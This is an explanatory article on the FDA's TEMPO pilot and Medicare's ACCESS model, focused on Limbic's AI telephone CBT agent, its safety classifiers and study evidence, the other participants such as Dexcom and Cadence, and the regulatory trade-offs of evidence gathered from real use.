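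As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized no generative AI-enabled device, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The closest thing to an exception is UpDoc's app, which uses a language model to talk to patients but leaves the medical decisions to a fixed protocol. The app adjusts insulin doses, and the FDA cleared it in the same category as drug dose calculators, according to the law firm Steptoe. More exactly, then, the FDA had cleared no device in which a language model does the main clinical work.

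### Who can join, and how Medicare pays

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a notice published in December 2025, sets out the pilot's terms. The agency began taking statements of interest on 2 January 2026 and plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. By 21 August it had chosen four companies in all, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

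The first area covers early risks to the heart, kidneys and metabolism, such as high blood pressure, obesity and prediabetes. The second covers established disease, including diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The others are chronic musculoskeletal pain, and depression or anxiety.

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, chose these areas for a ten-year payment experiment called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). Its first performance period began in July 2026. ACCESS pays care organizations on a recurring basis to manage a patient's condition and ties those payments to measurable results, such as lower blood pressure. Medicare can remove organizations that fall short and will publish results, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, reported in September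 that Medicare was already adding conditions to the program. The TEMPO notice names only the original conditions, so these additions don't automatically widen the pilot.

A device has to be finished, intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient care, and free of any potential for serious risk to patients. Its maker has to be based in the United States. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company meets this requirement if it is a legal entity in any state, has a federal tax number and keeps its device records at a registered US facility. Limbic, the London-based maker of the telephone therapist, presumably qualified this way.

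The test for serious risk is vaguer. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that the FDA hasn't defined a practical threshold or specified how much evidence a company needs to join.

### What the FDA waives, and what it wants in return

A company that wants to treat patients with an unauthorized device normally has to run a clinical study. The rules for such studies generally require informed consent and review by an ethics board. TEMPO participants can ask the FDA not to enforce these rules or the requirement for authorization. The agency decides case by case and may ask for warnings in the labeling or for certain records.

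The waiver covers only care under ACCESS. If Limbic offered the same treatment to a private insurer's patients, it would need authorization first.

In return, participants collect data on how patients do and share it with the FDA. The agency suggests that companies propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a schedule for interim reports, such as every six months. These reports would cover adverse events, new risks and progress. The FDA also offers "sprint" discussions, which aim to settle one question about the future marketing submission within a set time, such as 45 days.

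The pilot has no common end date. Each company is supposed to agree on a timeline with the FDA and then file a 510(k) or another marketing submission. In the FDA's training module on the pilot, CDRH official MiRa Jacobs said that TEMPO wasn't intended to replace a submission in the long term. Taking part doesn't make a favorable decision more likely, and the FDA may want more data than the pilot produced. The notice doesn't specify what happens to people in the middle of treatment if the agency refuses authorization or the company never applies.

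### Limbic's telephone therapist

Limbic's service, Unpacked, delivers cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which patients learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. An AI voice agent calls the patient for scheduled 20-minute sessions. The service works on a landline, and Limbic waives the copayment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Licensed clinicians review sessions and progress, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

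People with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders aren't eligible, and neither are people over 80 with signs of frailty. These exclusions remove many of the patients for whom a bad answer would be most dangerous, but a patient may still develop suicidal thoughts between the first call and the sixth.

The agent runs on a general-purpose foundation model inside what Limbic calls a cognitive layer. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) explains how this works. Before the foundation model sees a message, smaller models check it for danger and estimate the patient's state of mind. If they detect a risk, the system sends the patient to a human. Otherwise, it writes narrow instructions for the foundation model, then checks the draft reply before speaking it.

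Limbic has published scores for some of these checks. The one that looks for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others has an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines the share of risky messages that the check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A score of 0.69 could mean that the check catches 95% of risky messages but nearly half its alarms are false, which would be tolerable, or that it raises few false alarms but catches only 54% of risky messages, which would not. The FDA should therefore want both figures separately. Innolitics adds that the datasets seem to include messages Limbic used for tuning, so the scores may be too high.

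### 227 conversations and 22 judges

The best evidence for the agent is a randomized study that Limbic's researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They recruited 227 people with complaints such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live session with a licensed therapist, a foundation model on its own, or the same model inside Limbic's layer. Then 22 clinicians trained in CBT rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They scored each item on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale from 0 to 6.

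Sessions with the layer averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the foundation models alone, and scored higher than those led by human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored above a level that only the top tenth of the human-led ones reached. In a direct comparison, the clinicians preferred the sessions with the layer on every question, including whether they would trust the therapist with their own patients.

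This is a strong result, and the study is better designed than most of those behind authorized AI devices. But it measured experts' ratings of the therapy, not whether participants improved. Each participant had one session instead of a full course, and their complaints were milder than the clinically significant depression or anxiety that Unpacked treats. The experts read transcripts, so their ratings don't measure how well the agent handles a poor phone connection or a caller who is hard of hearing.

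The researchers also repeated the test with four foundation models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models differed in quality on their own, but scored about the same inside the layer. Innolitics thinks such results could support a change plan that lets a company replace its foundation model. The results suggest that average quality would stay about the same after such a replacement, but an average over a few hundred ordinary conversations provides very little information about rare dangerous replies.

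Limbic also analyzed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 real users. About 95% of those users came from a public well-being app in North America, so few were patients in treatment. A language model did most of the scoring, and clinicians scored 128 transcripts.

Some of Limbic's other research comes closer to measuring health outcomes, but it is on a different product. Limbic Care is an app that gives patients CBT exercises and conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic launches voice AI agent to help behavioral health orgs* reports that the app outperformed standard exercises at five sites in Britain's National Health Service when patients used it alongside group therapy led by humans. Limbic has also completed a trial testing whether the app reduces symptoms more than a PDF workbook does. Success with Limbic Care is only indirect evidence for Unpacked, where the AI conducts the therapy sessions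 itself.

The pilot could fill the largest gap by following patients through a whole course of treatment and recording their symptoms. It could also show how older people use the service, how many give up, and how often a clinician has to step in.

### Dexcom, and two less certain cases

| Company | Product | What it does in the pilot | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Gives guidance based on glucose readings and helps screen for diabetes | Yes, according to Innolitics |
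| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Proposes starting or changing blood pressure drugs | Sources disagree |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers CBT by phone | Yes |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults who have depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication | Not stated |

Dexcom became the first participant on 22 July 2026. Its TEMPO product goes much further than the wellness tips in its sensor app's weekly reports. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) describes the product as an aid in screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes that may also help lower blood sugar in people with prediabetes. These medical claims make it a device, even if it shares some underlying technology with the weekly reports. A falsely reassuring screening result could delay a diagnosis, which is a more serious harm than a poor wellness tip is likely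 to cause.

Becker's Behavioral Health counts Cadence's product as generative, but Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) finds that the published treatment logic is a fixed protocol with rule-based safety checks. Cadence (2026) mentions only "AI-assisted functionality". The company may use a generative model in the product, but there is no public sign that such a model chooses the drugs.

### Breakthrough designation

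Several generative devices that could never have joined TEMPO have instead received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is for devices that might treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. The designation gives the company earlier and more frequent contact with reviewers and priority when it files, but the company still can't sell the device until the FDA authorizes it. The FDA borrowed TEMPO's sprint discussions from the breakthrough program.

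MedTech Dive reports that Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners each have the designation for a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiology report. Modella AI has it for a tool that analyzes pathology images together with clinical data. So report-writing software is already in development, and its makers are talking to the FDA about what evidence to provide.

Limbic can treat patients now, but only within ACCESS, while Aidoc has to wait for authorization, which would let it sell to any hospital. The difference makes sense because a missed finding on an X-ray can be fatal and nobody can exclude the difficult patients in advance. Neither program promises authorization, and investors who read "selected by the FDA" or "breakthrough" as a verdict on the product are mistaken. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI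 would be helpful but not critical. Aidoc can already put its questions to reviewers, so it has less need for such guidance than companies that can't.

### Evidence from use, and who bears the risk

TEMPO is the closest thing to a real-world test of an idea in the August discussion paper, which is that the FDA might accept less evidence before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that existing rules predate generative AI and that the service lets each clinician support many more patients. Other supporters argue that a model may be obsolete before a multi-year trial ends.

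Critics object that participants largely set their own safety limits and decide which patients to exclude, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a blog post that presents both sides. Critics make similar complaints about most regulatory "sandboxes", in which governments relax rules to test new products. Brookings notes that critics accuse sandboxes of weakening essential consumer protections and starting a race to the bottom.

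The supporters are right that some harms appear only in large numbers. Suppose the agent seriously mishandles one patient in 500. A study with 227 participants would have only a 37% chance of including even one such case. A pilot with 3,000 patients would probably include about six. But those six people would have been harmed by a product whose effectiveness, in the FDA's own words on its participant page, the agency had "not yet" evaluated. (Innolitics writes that the FDA has in effect agreed there is enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. That is true only of this restricted market.)

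Data from real use is also worse than trial data at showing whether a treatment works. Before the pilot, for example, Cadence's staff ran a program for high blood pressure. Innolitics reports that among 23,638 patients, the share who reached their blood pressure goal rose from 21.5% to 36.6%. Cadence says its program "drives" this 70% relative increase, but the study had no control group, and the paper acknowledges that it couldn't separate the program's effect from what ordinary care would have achieved. Only 57% of patients were still taking measurements after a year, and people who stop may well be doing worse.

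Benefit is even harder to measure in depression, because many people seek help when they feel worst and would improve somewhat without treatment. The TEMPO notice doesn't ask for a comparison group. If Limbic ever has more patients than it can take, it could create one fairly cheaply by choosing at random who starts immediately and who starts two months later. Without a comparison group, the pilot could produce good evidence about safety but rather weak evidence about benefit.

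The clinicians are the main safeguard, and the payment model puts pressure on them. Harper said that ACCESS pays fairly low rates, set almost on the assumption that companies will use technology to cut costs. A clinician who supervises four times as many 20-minute sessions as they could conduct themselves has five minutes for each. Limbic employs these clinicians, makes the device and gets paid for the outcomes. Innolitics raises the same issue about Cadence, and suggests watching how often the staff overrule the software and whether anyone independent audits them. Paying for outcomes gives a company a reason to want its patients to recover, but also a reason to prefer patients who were likely to recover anyway. Medicare's risk adjustment can only partly correct for this.

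On balance, the case for the pilot is reasonable for Unpacked as it stands, with vulnerable patients excluded and a clinician responsible for each of the others. Many of these patients might otherwise wait for a therapist or turn to an unsupervised chatbot. The waiver of the research rules is harder to defend. Ethics review would add some delay, but someone outside the company would then check whether patients understand that they are helping to test the product.

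### What could reach the authors of the draft guidance

The FDA hasn't announced when it will have results. If participants report every six months from the date of their selection, Dexcom's first report is due in January 2027 and the other three in February. The second round would arrive in July and August, just before the end of fiscal 2027, when CDRH is supposed to have its draft guidance on generative AI ready. CDRH can therefore expect one useful round of data for the draft, and perhaps time for a quick look at the second. Companies may agree on other intervals, and marketing submissions will probably come later.

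Limbic's data could test a central idea of the discussion paper, that a company can measure a device's competence before sale much as examiners measure a doctor's. Limbic will have transcripts and symptom scores for the same patients. If patients whose sessions are rated higher also improve more, the FDA would have a good reason to accept such ratings as evidence. If the ratings are unrelated to recovery, the FDA should ask for outcome data in the draft guidance instead, at least for therapy.

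The safety alerts matter as much. CDRH could learn how many dangerous situations the software caught, how many only a clinician noticed, and how many both missed until the patient was harmed. A low number of interventions, like a low number of edits to a radiology draft, could mean either that there were few problems or that clinicians missed them, so the FDA could have independent clinicians review a random sample of sessions that nobody flagged.

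The interim reports go to the FDA, and the notice doesn't commit the agency to publishing them. Medicare's public directory will show patient outcomes for each care organization, but not the software's responses to patients. Unless CDRH releases at least a pooled summary of the reports with the draft, the public will have to comment on the draft's recommendations without seeing the best evidence for or against them.
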